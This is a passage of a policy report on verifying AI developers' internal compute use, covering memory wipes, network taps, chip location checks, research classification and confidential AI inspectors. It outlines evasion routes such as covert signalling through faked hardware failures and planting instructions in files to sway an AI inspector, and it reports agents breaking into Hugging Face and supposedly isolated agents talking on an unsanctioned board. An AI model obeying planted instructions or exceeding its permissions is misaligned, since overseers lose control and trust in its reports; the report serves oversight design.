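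To show that a server holds nothing undeclared, the verifier can use a larger version of the memory puzzle that Monfared and colleagues tried on single chips. Random data fills all of the server's memory, overwriting what was there, and the verifier asks for pieces of it. If the developer keeps 1% of the memory for something else, 300 requests have a 95% chance of exposing this, by the same formula as before. The server then reloads only what the developer has declared. A hidden training run would lose its progress each time the memory was overwritten, unless the developer had saved it elsewhere.

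Amodo Design, an engineering firm, has begun testing such wipes, and samdorey's *Memory Wipes* reports the first results. Sending over the network enough random data to wipe a whole rack would take two to three hours, so the server generates the data itself from a short key. Each value depends on earlier ones, so a cheating server would have to compute at least 65,536 hashes to recover a value it had deleted. Its CPU could compute only about 40,900 in the millisecond allowed for an answer.

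Amodo estimates from tests on H200 chips that wiping one tray of GB200 chips would take 43 minutes, not counting its disks. At one wipe a day, the developer would lose 3% of its compute, the equivalent of 300 of its 10,000 chips. Disks are much slower to fill, so including them could raise the time to more than 24 hours. Amodo is therefore considering data centres that keep the disks apart from the chips. The wipe has to cover all the connected memory at once, since otherwise the developer could move hidden data to memory that isn't being wiped.

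### Reinforcement learning across the boundary

Some proposals also limit how much data may cross the boundary. Chips that train a model together exchange huge volumes of numbers, far more data than the text that chips mostly exchange when serving a model. A limit just high enough for that text should therefore make training very slow.

Sceptics have objected that such a limit might barely slow reinforcement learning, because most of that work can be inference. If generating attempts takes 70% of the chips, the developer could generate them on 2,000 monitored chips and run the training steps on about 860 chips in a secret data centre. It would still have to send updated weights to the monitored chips and finished attempts back, but it could reduce this traffic by compressing the updates, sending them less often and sending back only the most useful attempts.

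Recomputation is a serious obstacle to this plan, because the attempts come from a model the developer hasn't declared. The sceptics answered that if verifiers tolerate mismatches in 1% of the output, 1% of the answers could come from the hidden model. Others replied that the tolerance applies to the tokens within each answer. An answer from a different model would contain far more mismatches, including tokens to which the declared model assigns very low probability. Requiring exact matches would make such answers even harder to hide.

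The disagreement has since narrowed. Accurate recomputation and memory challenges now seem feasible at fairly short notice, even to some former skeptics. A remaining longer-term worry is that AI-driven research could find training methods that need much less communication.

The manifest also makes it harder for a developer to hide a training run it has promised to declare, because the manifest has to name the weights behind each answer. If the developer names every update, the record will show a model that changes every few hours, which is a clear sign of training. If it keeps naming the old weights, the re-runs will stop matching the recorded answers.

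The verifier also needs a way to recognise a training program that the developer has presented as inference. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a test based, roughly, on whether a verifier can reproduce parts of the work separately from the rest. This is possible for inference because a model's answer depends only on fixed weights and a small amount of input, whereas the result of a training run depends on all the data that went before. The paper argues that a data centre could not pass the test while carrying out a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed to evade it, and that the developer would not have to reveal confidential information. The test would suit chips that the log lists as serving customers, but it would not rule out experiments much smaller than a frontier run.

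### Agents whose requests stay in the building

How well recording captures internal use depends heavily on where the taps are. Cankaya and colleagues place them between the data centre and the outside world, and assume that most of the traffic is answers to customers. But a research agent may run on a server in the same data centre as the chips that run its model, so its requests would never reach those taps.

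Cankaya suggests that the boundary could be as small as a single pod. Requests from other parts of the building would then cross a tap, whoever sent them. With 250 chips in each pod, the developer would have to equip 40 boundaries.

The verifier would gain a committed record of the agents' requests and the model's responses. Unlike power draw, the text of a request will often distinguish an agent from a customer using the same model. The verifier could also check the developer's usage log against this record. The log is wrong if it omits a sampled request from an agent or lists it as customer service.

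Some agents could still escape most of this scrutiny. If an agent's program and its test environment run inside the same pod as the model, thousands of messages may pass between them without crossing the boundary, and the tap would record only the original instruction and the final result. To check that result, the verifier would have to replay the whole session, including every program the agent ran. Cankaya wants almost all outgoing traffic to be reproducible in this way, but is unsure how feasible that is even for simpler services.

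A tap at the boundary makes it hard to get the results of hidden work out, but doesn't prevent the work. That is a strong defence when the result is a terabyte of weights, but a much weaker one when the developer only wants to know which of two training methods worked better, because the answer is a single bit.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a developer could send about 13 bits by faking a hardware failure partway through a long answer, because the point where the answer breaks off can encode a message. At normal failure rates, 10,000 chips would have about five failures a day. The developer could therefore learn the outcome of about 60 hidden comparisons a day without an unusual number of failures. The verifier would have to rely on memory challenges and on accounting for the chips' time to rule out the experiments themselves.

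### Why training is harder to tap

When chips in different servers train a model together, they exchange results over a separate backend network, which is much faster than the frontend. Taps there would have to handle far more data, and any device that delayed the traffic would slow the training. The data is also hard to interpret, because a verifier can't tell from a block of numbers what text the model was learning from. Cankaya's options are to draw the boundary around the whole training cluster, so that these exchanges stay inside it, or to tap the backend cables and record random samples.

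Training is also harder to re-run than a single request to a model. To repeat a request, the verifier needs the declared weights and a short text, but a training step starts from the state left by all the earlier steps. At 16 bytes per weight, that state takes up 16 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights, and the developer would have to save it regularly so that the verifier could start from the nearest copy. Some common training software also adds numbers in an unpredictable order, so a re-run can give slightly different results. Cankaya notes that predictable alternatives exist and that frontier developers already tend to prefer them because they make training more stable.

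An experiment small enough to fit inside a pod is easier to check than a giant run. Its code, data and results all pass through the tap, so the verifier can repeat it from start to finish. But repeating an experiment takes far more computation than repeating a request. If the average experiment uses eight chips for ten hours, repeating 300 of them takes 24,000 GPU-hours, or 3.6% of what the developer's 2,000 research chips can do in two weeks. If all 300 matched, the verifier could be 95% confident that the developer had misreported the code, data or results of no more than 1% of its experiments. The matches would not show whether the developer had labelled the experiments' purposes correctly.

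## Locating chips and finding undeclared ones

Recording traffic and re-running jobs can cover only the chips that the verifier knows about. If a developer declares 10,000 chips but has 12,000, it could pass every check described so far while using the other 2,000 for undeclared research. The tools for finding such chips come mostly from export enforcement, which is concerned with chips smuggled into forbidden countries.

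### How a delay limits a distance

Ping-based location verification works by timing a chip's answers. The verifier sets up landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. A landmark sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the private key sealed inside it, and the landmark measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back:

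Maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply arrives within 1 millisecond, the chip is at most about 100 km away. It is probably much closer, because signing takes time, network equipment adds delay and cables rarely run straight. Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so a verifier who suspects a dedicated radio link should use a limit of 150 km.

Congestion delays replies, so it can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer. A reply from 1,000 km away takes at least 10 milliseconds, so one that takes 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 500 km, though it may be closer. The verifier can tighten this limit by sending many pings and using the fastest reply. The limit holds as long as nobody has copied the chip's signing key. With a copy, a small device beside the landmark could answer for a chip on another continent.

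A ping can prove that a chip is near a place but not that it is far away, because the operator can deliberately delay the reply. An exporter would therefore require proof that the chip is where it should be, rather than proof that it is outside China.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favours this method because it is harder to fake than GPS, although it is less precise. Researchers have combined readings from several landmarks to estimate locations with a median error under 100 km. That is usually enough to identify the country, but a chip within 100 km of a server in Singapore could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia.

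### Pings backed by inspections

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cautiously endorsed location checks. It judged the possible methods by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and found pings and physical inspections the most feasible. Pings did better than other electronic location methods, inventory software, video inspections, and inspections of hardware the operator mails in. They also cost less than physical inspections and scale better to large numbers of chips.

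CSET therefore proposes pinging chips routinely and sending inspectors to investigate leads. It recommends that regulators first let companies choose their own methods. After a trial period, regulators could require particular methods or keep the choice open. A certified third party would run the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

CSET expects such a system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but it also thinks location checks have significant shortcomings that get too little attention in the debate. One shortcoming is that a chip must be switched on and connected to respond. *Near-Term Verification Methods* similarly notes that pings reveal little while chips are in transit or storage.

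The published cost estimates are modest but cover different things. IAPS puts the initial set-up at under $1 million, while CSET calls the cost of a full system feasible but "non-trivial". The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, mostly for the equivalent of 10 extra full-time officials. That figure excludes what manufacturers would spend on building the location checks.

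### The Chip Security Act

That bill would require exporters to secure advanced AI chips with a mechanism that detects diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By early December it was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. Faisal, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), wrote on December 4 that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, had agreed to include it and two other chip bills. Congress had yet to release the final text.

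The semiconductor industry has disputed whether the mechanism would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA had said otherwise in private. He recalled the company's reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said NVIDIA's representatives never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

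Foster's account is one side's memory of a private conversation, but there is other evidence that verifying a chip's location is feasible. He had earlier told Reuters, in *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, that much of the necessary technology was already built into NVIDIA's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a demonstration on H100s. It seems that a cooperative owner can prove roughly where a chip is, but a demonstration with a willing owner doesn't show whether the method would work against a determined smuggler.

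The bill also gives the Commerce Department several weaker options. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed periodic audits, pings and periodic certifications by American companies that all their chips are accounted for. Certification may be adequate when the suspect is a foreign buyer and the American company is a trusted intermediary. It doesn't help when the American company is the prover, because the verifier would have to take the company's word that its chips are accounted for.

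Audits could be weak too. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the committee's text calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random. With enough notice, an operator could move chips before inspectors arrived or borrow some to fill a gap. The same text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

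The bill's scope is the more basic limitation for checks on internal use. The text Rehman quotes applies to chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one, so a developer that kept all 10,000 chips in Texas would not have to prove anything about them.

### What NVIDIA's software already does

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool for customers to monitor how their chips perform across data centres. Customers can also use it to prove each chip's identity and location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the software estimates location from server telemetry and communication delays.

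On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would make the tool mandatory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool's records feed audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. NVIDIA will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. The announcement came less than three weeks after Foster's interview and makes it hard to defend the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for customers who install the software as told.

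Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, ten times as many as the developer in the example has. That is still a small share of the industry's chips, since Google alone has the equivalent of millions of H100s. The new requirement also leaves out American companies, which include most of the developers whose internal use is in dispute. It would, however, cover chips that those developers rent from foreign neoclouds.

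### Matching chips to a registry

Pings locate chips already on the verifier's list. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after it changes owners several times. That body could be the Bureau of Industry and Security, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Its list would be a chip registry, which may be more useful than pings for verifying internal AI use.

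With a registry, the verifier can compare how many chips are registered to the developer, how many the developer declares, and how many respond from the declared sites when pinged. If the developer bought 12,000 chips and declares 10,000, the verifier can find the difference from the registry without pinging any chips.

A smarter developer would declare all 12,000 chips and say that 2,000 are spares in a warehouse. Switched-off chips never respond, so their failure to do so wouldn't be suspicious. An inspector would have to visit, but the visit could be short. If a tenth of the supposed spares are missing, checking 30 random serial numbers has a 96% chance of revealing it. This works only if the inspector picks the numbers on arrival and the developer doesn't have time to bring chips back from elsewhere.

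Pings can't replace this kind of count inside a declared building either. A chip that should be in one data centre could be in an unmonitored one across town and still answer within a millisecond. A landmark server in the building could in principle set a much tighter limit, since a round trip of 0.01 milliseconds corresponds to a distance of 1 km, but the chip would probably take longer than that to sign its reply.

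A registry could miss chips sold before it began, chips that changed hands through intermediaries, and chips from manufacturers that don't take part. Google designs its own TPUs and uses many of them itself, so there may be no sale to record. The Decoder's *Lawmakers in the US support mandatory tracking of AI chip exports* notes that Google already tracks its own chips with similar technology. But if Google is the developer under scrutiny, those records come from the prover, so the verifier would want to compare them with figures from the factory that made the chips.

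Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would go further by requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. A registry gives inspectors a lead when a chip fails to report. Foster's licence should also prevent that chip from doing useful work, which would make hiding chips much less attractive.

### Rented chips and chips abroad

Even a complete and accurate map of the developer's chips would not show what any of them was doing. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Chip Security Act, presents this as a privacy advantage, stressing that the location software would not let anyone see which models a chip trains, what data it processes or what computations it runs. The privacy argument is sound, but the same limit means that location checks can help verify only completeness, not accuracy or compliance.

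A chip's location also doesn't identify its user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running regional cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The same problem arises if a developer rents 2,000 chips under another company's name. The registry would list the cloud company as the owner and location checks would place the chips in its building, so neither would show anything wrong.

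To find rented chips, the verifier needs the cloud companies' customer records. Their main advantage over the developer's own log is that someone else keeps them. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and xAI, all of which also develop AI models and have little reason to help a competitor cheat. If a cloud company reports that it billed the developer for 1.3 million chip-hours in a month and the developer's log shows 600,000, one of the figures is wrong. The comparison fails if the developer rents through a shell company, so the cloud company would have to verify its customers' identities. It also fails if the cloud company is the developer's partner and shares its interest in research.

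Export enforcement faces the same difficulty, because a Chinese company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent one in another country. The Commerce Department has issued new rules on remote access to GPU servers. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the rules concern countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. NVIDIA says it will apply them worldwide. Records collected to show that no forbidden customer is using a chip could also show how many chips an American developer rents, if record-sharing rules allowed it.

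Pings are most useful for chips that the developer holds abroad. A regulator can inspect a building in its own country, but inspecting one elsewhere requires the consent of another government, or at least of the company, whereas a ping crosses the border in milliseconds. If the developer moved 2,000 declared chips from Texas to the Gulf, their replies to a landmark in Texas would immediately become slower, and the verifier could ask why. Foreign chips are also the ones that the Chip Security Act would cover.

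### Data centres that nobody declared

The hardest case is a data centre that appears in no declaration, full of chips that appear in no registry. How likely a verifier is to find it depends mainly on its size. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its share of the server and the cooling. At 40% utilisation, hidden sites of different sizes compare as follows:

| Hidden chips | Power draw | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
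|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 megawatts | 289 days | 79 years |
| 2,000 | 2.8 megawatts | 14 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |

A site with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a small city. It needs its own substation and extensive cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph, and the power company will know about it. A site with 2,000 chips could fit in part of an ordinary industrial building, and 100 chips need only 13 servers.

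The sites that are hard to find are therefore too small for a frontier training run but large enough for experiments. An agreement that limits only giant runs can still work if these sites go undetected, but the developer could use them to break its promises. Using 2,000 hidden chips for research would put it far over its cap, and even 100 would be enough to break its promise to declare every training run.

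Baker and colleagues consider satellite images and other open sources too weak to rely on alone, and treat them as supplements to verification. Three of their main methods depend on people and could be used to look for hidden data centres: protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. All three have precedents, and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. But Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear, so it would be unwise to estimate the probability of finding a hidden site.

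The chance that someone reports an undeclared site depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person who works there has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 64% with 50 people and 10% with five. These figures are invented, but they suggest why small sites are also safer for the developer in this respect, particularly if AI agents do most of the research there.

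Undeclared chips may be easier to find through financial records. At $2 an hour, running 2,000 chips all year costs about $35 million. That would add a fifth to the compute spending of a developer whose declared chips cost $175 million a year, and a financial auditor would have a fair chance of noticing it. But for a company of Anthropic's size, which spent $8.9 billion on compute in half a year, it would be about 0.2% of annual compute spending.

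## Telling capabilities research from other internal work

Even if the verifier has found all of the developer's chips and has an accurate record of what each one ran, it can't calculate how much compute went to capabilities research, because that depends on what the work was for. Hidden training changes a chip's power draw, but a change of purpose may not alter anything a sensor can measure. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem out of their network tap design, which records workloads but doesn't determine whether a rule allows them.

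### The same job for different reasons

Each of these jobs could run on the same model and the same chips for either reason:

| Job | A reason that doesn't count toward the cap | A reason that does |
|---|---|---|
| Find a bug in a training script | A customer wants help with its own model | A researcher is preparing the developer's next model |
| Fix a memory leak in the software that runs models | Customers' sessions keep crashing | Reinforcement learning rollouts keep crashing |
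| Write 100,000 trick questions | To test whether a model refuses dangerous requests | To give the next model harder problems to practise on |
| Score two versions of a model | To decide whether either is safe to release | To decide which training method to keep |

An access key would show whether a customer or a researcher asked for help with the training script. But the two versions of the scoring job could contain exactly the same tokens, because they differ in what people do with the scores afterwards.

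Coding agents can also mix purposes within a single session. Suppose an agent works overnight and its experiments use 1,000 GPU-hours: 600 on testing a misuse filter, 250 on the memory leak, and 150 on comparing training settings for the next model. If such sessions occupy 1,000 of the developer's 10,000 chips, the total depends heavily on how the verifier counts them:

| What counts as capabilities research | Share of the session | Share of all the developer's compute |
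|---|---|---|
| Only the work aimed at the next model | 15% | 1.5% |
| That work and the memory fix, which also helps rollouts | 40% | 4% |
| The whole session, because part of it is capabilities research | 100% | 10% |

The agents would use from 7.5% to half of the developer's 20% allowance. An auditor can use the links in the usage log to separate the experiments, but not the agent's reading and planning, which may serve all of them.

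### Where to draw the line

Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute by its effects. It is mainly used for experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these. They discuss where to draw the boundary in a separate supplement, but think the exact position matters little as long as developers can't use "non-capabilities" compute in ways that greatly advance capabilities.

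However, the definition uses two different thresholds. It counts work with "any" positive effect on capabilities as capabilities compute, but it also allows non-capabilities R&D to have "minimal" effects. Nearly all technical work at an AI company improves capabilities a little, so the stricter threshold would leave almost no R&D outside the cap. The looser one is more practical, but someone has to decide which effects are minimal.

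Westover and Sheffield (2026) published a fuller definition on the same day in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, with feedback from Larsen. They want a definition under which a cap would slow progress even if companies relabelled or adjusted their work to get around it. They also want experts to largely agree on how to classify an activity, even when those experts disagree about how useful it is.

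Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities research would meet all of these requirements. Westover and Sheffield make exceptions so that companies can use the rest of their compute for safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. The exceptions include "narrow" safety work and "narrow" product development, but they would drop either one if it proved too hard to judge. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than leave real capabilities research uncapped.

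Others would classify research by its goals. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *defining alignment research* suggests that work is alignment research if its goals are primarily about making AI systems aligned. This matches how researchers talk, but it works poorly for a verifier because a developer can claim any goal. IFP would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Listed activities are easier to check than goals or effects, but developers could design new methods that the list doesn't cover.

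### Hard cases

**Safety research that raises capability.** Suppose a safety team builds a grader that catches agents cheating on programming tests. The grader makes the next model more honest, but it also makes reinforcement learning work better, because the model is no longer rewarded for fake solutions. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, the whole project counts as capabilities research, so its compute comes out of the 20%. That closes a large loophole, but it discourages safety work that improves the product, which companies are otherwise most willing to fund. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* presents an economic model in which committing to fixed shares of compute before knowing how well safety research will work has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capability.

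An evaluation can be safety work, capabilities research, or both. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon seems clearly to be safety work, but a test of programming skill can inform both a risk assessment and the choice of training method. The log records whether a model's output feeds into training, so it would miss a researcher who only uses the score to choose a method. A cautious verifier would count an evaluation as capabilities research whenever the people who train models see its results.

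**Synthetic data.** Generating training data counts as capabilities research, so the classification depends on how the data is used, which may change. The developer might generate conversations in March to train a misuse filter, then add them to the next model's training data in June. If it had committed to a hash of each dataset, the verifier could spot the reuse and correct the March figures. But if the developer rewrote the conversations first, the hash would change and the verifier could miss the reuse. Dean and Larsen anticipate such rewriting for customers' conversations, which count towards capabilities even if the developer paraphrases them before training on them.

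Work that makes serving software more efficient also speeds up rollouts in reinforcement learning. Suppose rollouts take 70% of the time in the developer's reinforcement learning, and an engineer doubles their speed. The same job then takes 65% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 2), so the 2,000 research chips do as much as about 3,080 did before. The engineer may have needed only a few chips to develop and test the change, so this work would barely count against a cap on compute even if the verifier classified it correctly.

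Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. That is reasonable for calculating a percentage, but small experiments can matter a great deal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate by Barnett that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Eight chips are 0.08% of the developer's total.

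However, Scher also reports that practitioners say many ideas work in small experiments but scale poorly, and that the benefits of several of the most important innovations depend on the scale of training. If developers must test promising ideas on many chips before relying on them, a cap will slow them down even though it can't stop the small experiments. Researchers disagree about how far compute limits AI research, so it is hard to predict how much a cap would achieve.

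### Approved models and team records

Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research but takes no position on which research to limit. One is to restrict chips to approved models. The verifier would keep a list of hashes of permitted weights and agent software, and attested system software would block anything else from loading, or at least report it.

To enforce such a list, the verifier needs to know what is running now, which may differ from what the operator set up. NVIDIA's *Validating GPU Platforms with Runtime AI Inventory* (2026) addresses a similar problem for companies that run large clusters, and notes that the configuration recorded at setup is not enough to track what actually runs. An inventory made for the operator's own use would need attestation before an outsider could rely on it.

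Lists of approved models suit chips that serve a few finished models to customers. Research constantly produces new weights, so a list would either block it or need continual updates. A list also doesn't control what an approved model is used for, so a model that serves customers can also help design its successor.

Access records tied to teams are better evidence of a job's purpose. If the safety team has its own access keys and chips, the verifier can count its jobs separately and ask why a safety key launched a large training run. But a team's name is weak evidence of what its members do, because the developer could move capabilities researchers into the safety team or share a key between teams.

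Scher also suggests that organisations register their research plans for review in advance. The developer would have to commit to a purpose before it knew which jobs the verifier would examine. If a plan to "reduce false refusals" led to 40 experiments on mathematical reasoning, the developer would need to explain why. Another check is to test models for capability gains that the declared research can't explain. This check doesn't depend on the labels, but it wouldn't identify the mislabelled jobs, and the verifier would have to predict how fast honest research should progress.

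### AI inspectors

A verifier has to read the code, plans and agents' transcripts and decide what they were for. Developers don't want outsiders to see this material, and there is far too much of it for people to read. Several proposals therefore give the job to an AI model that works in isolation and reports only its verdict.

In Cankaya's design, inspector agents read the sampled traffic on the guarded computers inside the developer's building. They can do this long after the traffic was sampled, so a developer that disguises its work has to fool future inspectors as well as current ones. Scher proposes a broader version that screens all of an organisation's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents. It might report that a program contains a new training algorithm without revealing how the algorithm works.

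In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) built a prototype of a confidential inspector. The owner of the private files first hashes each file and signs the list of hashes. The inspector, an AI agent whose code both sides can examine, runs in a trusted execution environment and proves this by attestation. The verifier has its own AI agent, which breaks a broad question into simple ones that the inspector can answer with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The inspector searches the files and reads those it needs to answer each question, checking each file against the signed list. Both sides sign a running hash of everything that passes between the inspector and the files.

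The limited answers protect the owner's secrets. Each answer is one of four options and reveals at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits. That is too little to copy a program or a model's weights, but it could give away a few important facts about a research project.

Rowstron tested the prototype on the public code for 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. The verifier asked five broad questions about each codebase, which took between 20 and 85 minutes:

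| What the verifier asked | Result with the right paper | Result with a randomly chosen wrong paper |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement what the paper describes? | 18 yes, 2 partly, 1 no | 21 no |
| Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from the code? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no |
| Is the code complete and tested, is it of production quality, and is its cryptography correct? | 63 answers | 18 of the 63 answers changed |

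The prototype rejected every mismatched pair of paper and code. When it audited its own code, it also detected that a draft of Rowstron's paper described limits on the number of questions, but the program had none. For internal work, the verifier could similarly check whether an experiment's code matches the plan that the developer registered.

The other questions needed more judgement, and their answers were less stable. They concerned only the code, which was the same in both rounds, yet 29% of the answers changed when the verifier had a different paper. Rowstron thinks the changed answers were mostly borderline cases. Asking whether a project has more than a minimal effect on capabilities seems closer to these questions than to comparing code with a paper.

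Rowstron also compared the inspector's results with those of Gemini CLI, a coding tool that had full access to the files. The two disagreed on 11 of the 105 answers, all to the less stable questions. In one case, the inspector had judged a codebase complete although its source files were empty shells. Both relied on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and may share mistakes, which weakens the evidence from their agreement on the other 94 answers. Stronger models released since then would probably do better.

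The prototype's security also needs more work. Rowstron's computer lacked a suitable trusted execution environment, so the experiment only simulated one. The inspector sent what it read to a model outside the protected area, which a developer probably wouldn't accept for its research code. Running the model inside that area on protected GPUs could solve this.

It is harder to stop the owner from planting instructions in the files that tell the inspector to give a favourable answer. Rowstron doesn't claim to prevent this. The owner must plant the instructions before the audit, and the signed record will preserve evidence of them. But the owner keeps that record private, so the threat of exposure works only if a court or regulator can demand the record.

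The inspector must also see the right files. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that an automated inspector needs input that covers everything relevant to the rule and reflects the system's current state. A developer could submit a sanitized copy of its code and run something else. To detect this, the verifier would have to match the files' hashes to those that attested system software recorded when the job ran. Scher warns that outsiders must be able to confirm that the review happens whenever it should, and that the AI reviewer is competent and isn't trying to sabotage the process.

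Estimating a percentage takes more records than catching a single lie. Suppose 20% of the developer's compute goes to capabilities research, and an inspector who makes no mistakes classifies 300 records sampled in proportion to compute. In 95% of such samples, the estimate will fall within about 4.5 percentage points of the true share. With 3,000 records, the margin shrinks to about 1.4 points.

The verifier can correct for the inspector's errors if it knows how common they are. For example, if 20% of the work is capabilities research, an inspector that misses 10% of it and wrongly flags 5% of other work would flag 22% of the total (0.9 × 20% + 0.05 × 80%). But those error rates come from test cases, and they may not hold if a developer learns what the inspector tends to approve and describes its projects accordingly.

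Inspection by AI can also be expensive and raise doubts about the verifier's independence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the break-in used $400,000 worth of tokens, on credits that OpenAI paid for. A verifier that depends on the developer for its inspectors' computing power is in a weak position to demand more computing power.

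### Three rules and the judgement they need

A verifier could avoid many of these difficulties by enforcing a different rule. The developer might promise to stay below a total amount of training compute, to use only approved models internally, or to limit capabilities research as in the example:

| Rule | What the verifier must establish | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on total training compute | How many operations went into training | Which supporting work, such as rollouts, counts as training |
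| Ban on internal use of unapproved models | Which weights ran on chips that weren't serving customers | Which models to approve, and which exceptions to allow |
| Cap on capabilities research | How much compute each job used, and what it was for | How to classify every borderline job |

A training cap needs the least judgement because it treats safety training and capabilities training alike. But it also limits useful safety work, and it leaves open other routes to progress. *Beyond Compute* notes that a finished model can make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem, and that cheap additions after training, such as teaching it to use a web browser, can improve it significantly. A training cap would also allow unlimited research by agents, as long as they did little training.

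A ban on unapproved models targets those agents directly. The simplest version approves models by age. The developer would commit to a hash of the weights when training finished, and the model would automatically join the approved list nine months later. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a LessWrong post, also considers approving models by capability, so that a developer could use any model no more capable than those it had trained some months earlier. This would require a reliable measure of capability. Approval based on risk would require still more judgement. The AI Futures Project warns that rules based on subjective risk assessments are more vulnerable to malicious or incompetent governments.

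Even a ban based on a model's age needs exceptions. A model in reinforcement learning has to produce rollouts before anyone can approve it, and safety teams have to test new models before release. A developer could exploit these exceptions by asking a new model to write better training code, calling it an evaluation, and keeping the code, so the verifier would still have to judge the job's purpose. If the ban applies only to AI research, as in the version that elifland and romeo discuss, the verifier also has to distinguish research from other internal work.

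They consider compute caps about as good as such delays, or slightly better. If politics were no obstacle, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a delay has longer-term benefits. Combining them would also help the verifier. If the developer wrongly labelled some research as product work, the agents doing it would still have to use an older model. Both rules can still fail on unmonitored chips.

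### How much freedom an agent has

An agent's autonomy is what it may do without a person's approval, and for how long. Two agents running the same model on the same chips can differ greatly in autonomy. One may suggest changes for a researcher to review, while the other spends a week choosing experiments, launching them and acting on the results without approval.

Attestation can verify some of the limits. If an agent's code prevents it from starting a job on more than eight chips without a signed approval, and the measurement covers the settings, the verifier can confirm that the limit was in place at launch. Companies are already building tools to restrict agents. *NVIDIA and over 100 partners launch open AI agent safety platform* (Daws, 2026) describes a platform based on hardware monitoring and sandboxing, which confines a running program to permitted actions. A developer could base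 its claims to a verifier on such restrictions.

The usage log also makes it possible to roughly measure an agent's autonomy by counting the GPU-hours that the agent and the jobs it launched used between human approvals. A rise from 10 GPU-hours to 1,000 would suggest that people were supervising the agent less closely. This measure would miss an agent that made important decisions using very little compute.

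Human approval is much harder to verify. A signature shows that someone used a researcher's key, but not that the researcher understood the request. If one person approves 400 experiments in an eight-hour day, each gets an average of 72 seconds. An inspector could see that pace in the log, but couldn't use the log to tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything after waiting long enough to seem careful. The researcher could also give the agent broad authority in one sentence, such as "improve the training method however you like", which an inspector would have to read and interpret.

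Agents leave more written evidence than people, since their instructions and actions pass through computers that can record them. Scher adds that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring employees. A verifier could therefore demand complete transcripts from research agents, where it might get only project summaries from human researchers. But Scher also notes that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, so the developer could run some of its agents where nobody was recording them.

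Agents may also exceed the permissions their developer gave them. In its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. A report of their permissions would have listed them as isolated, so the verifier would need to compare reported permissions with independent records of what the agents did, such as traffic from network taps.

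## Resistance to tampering

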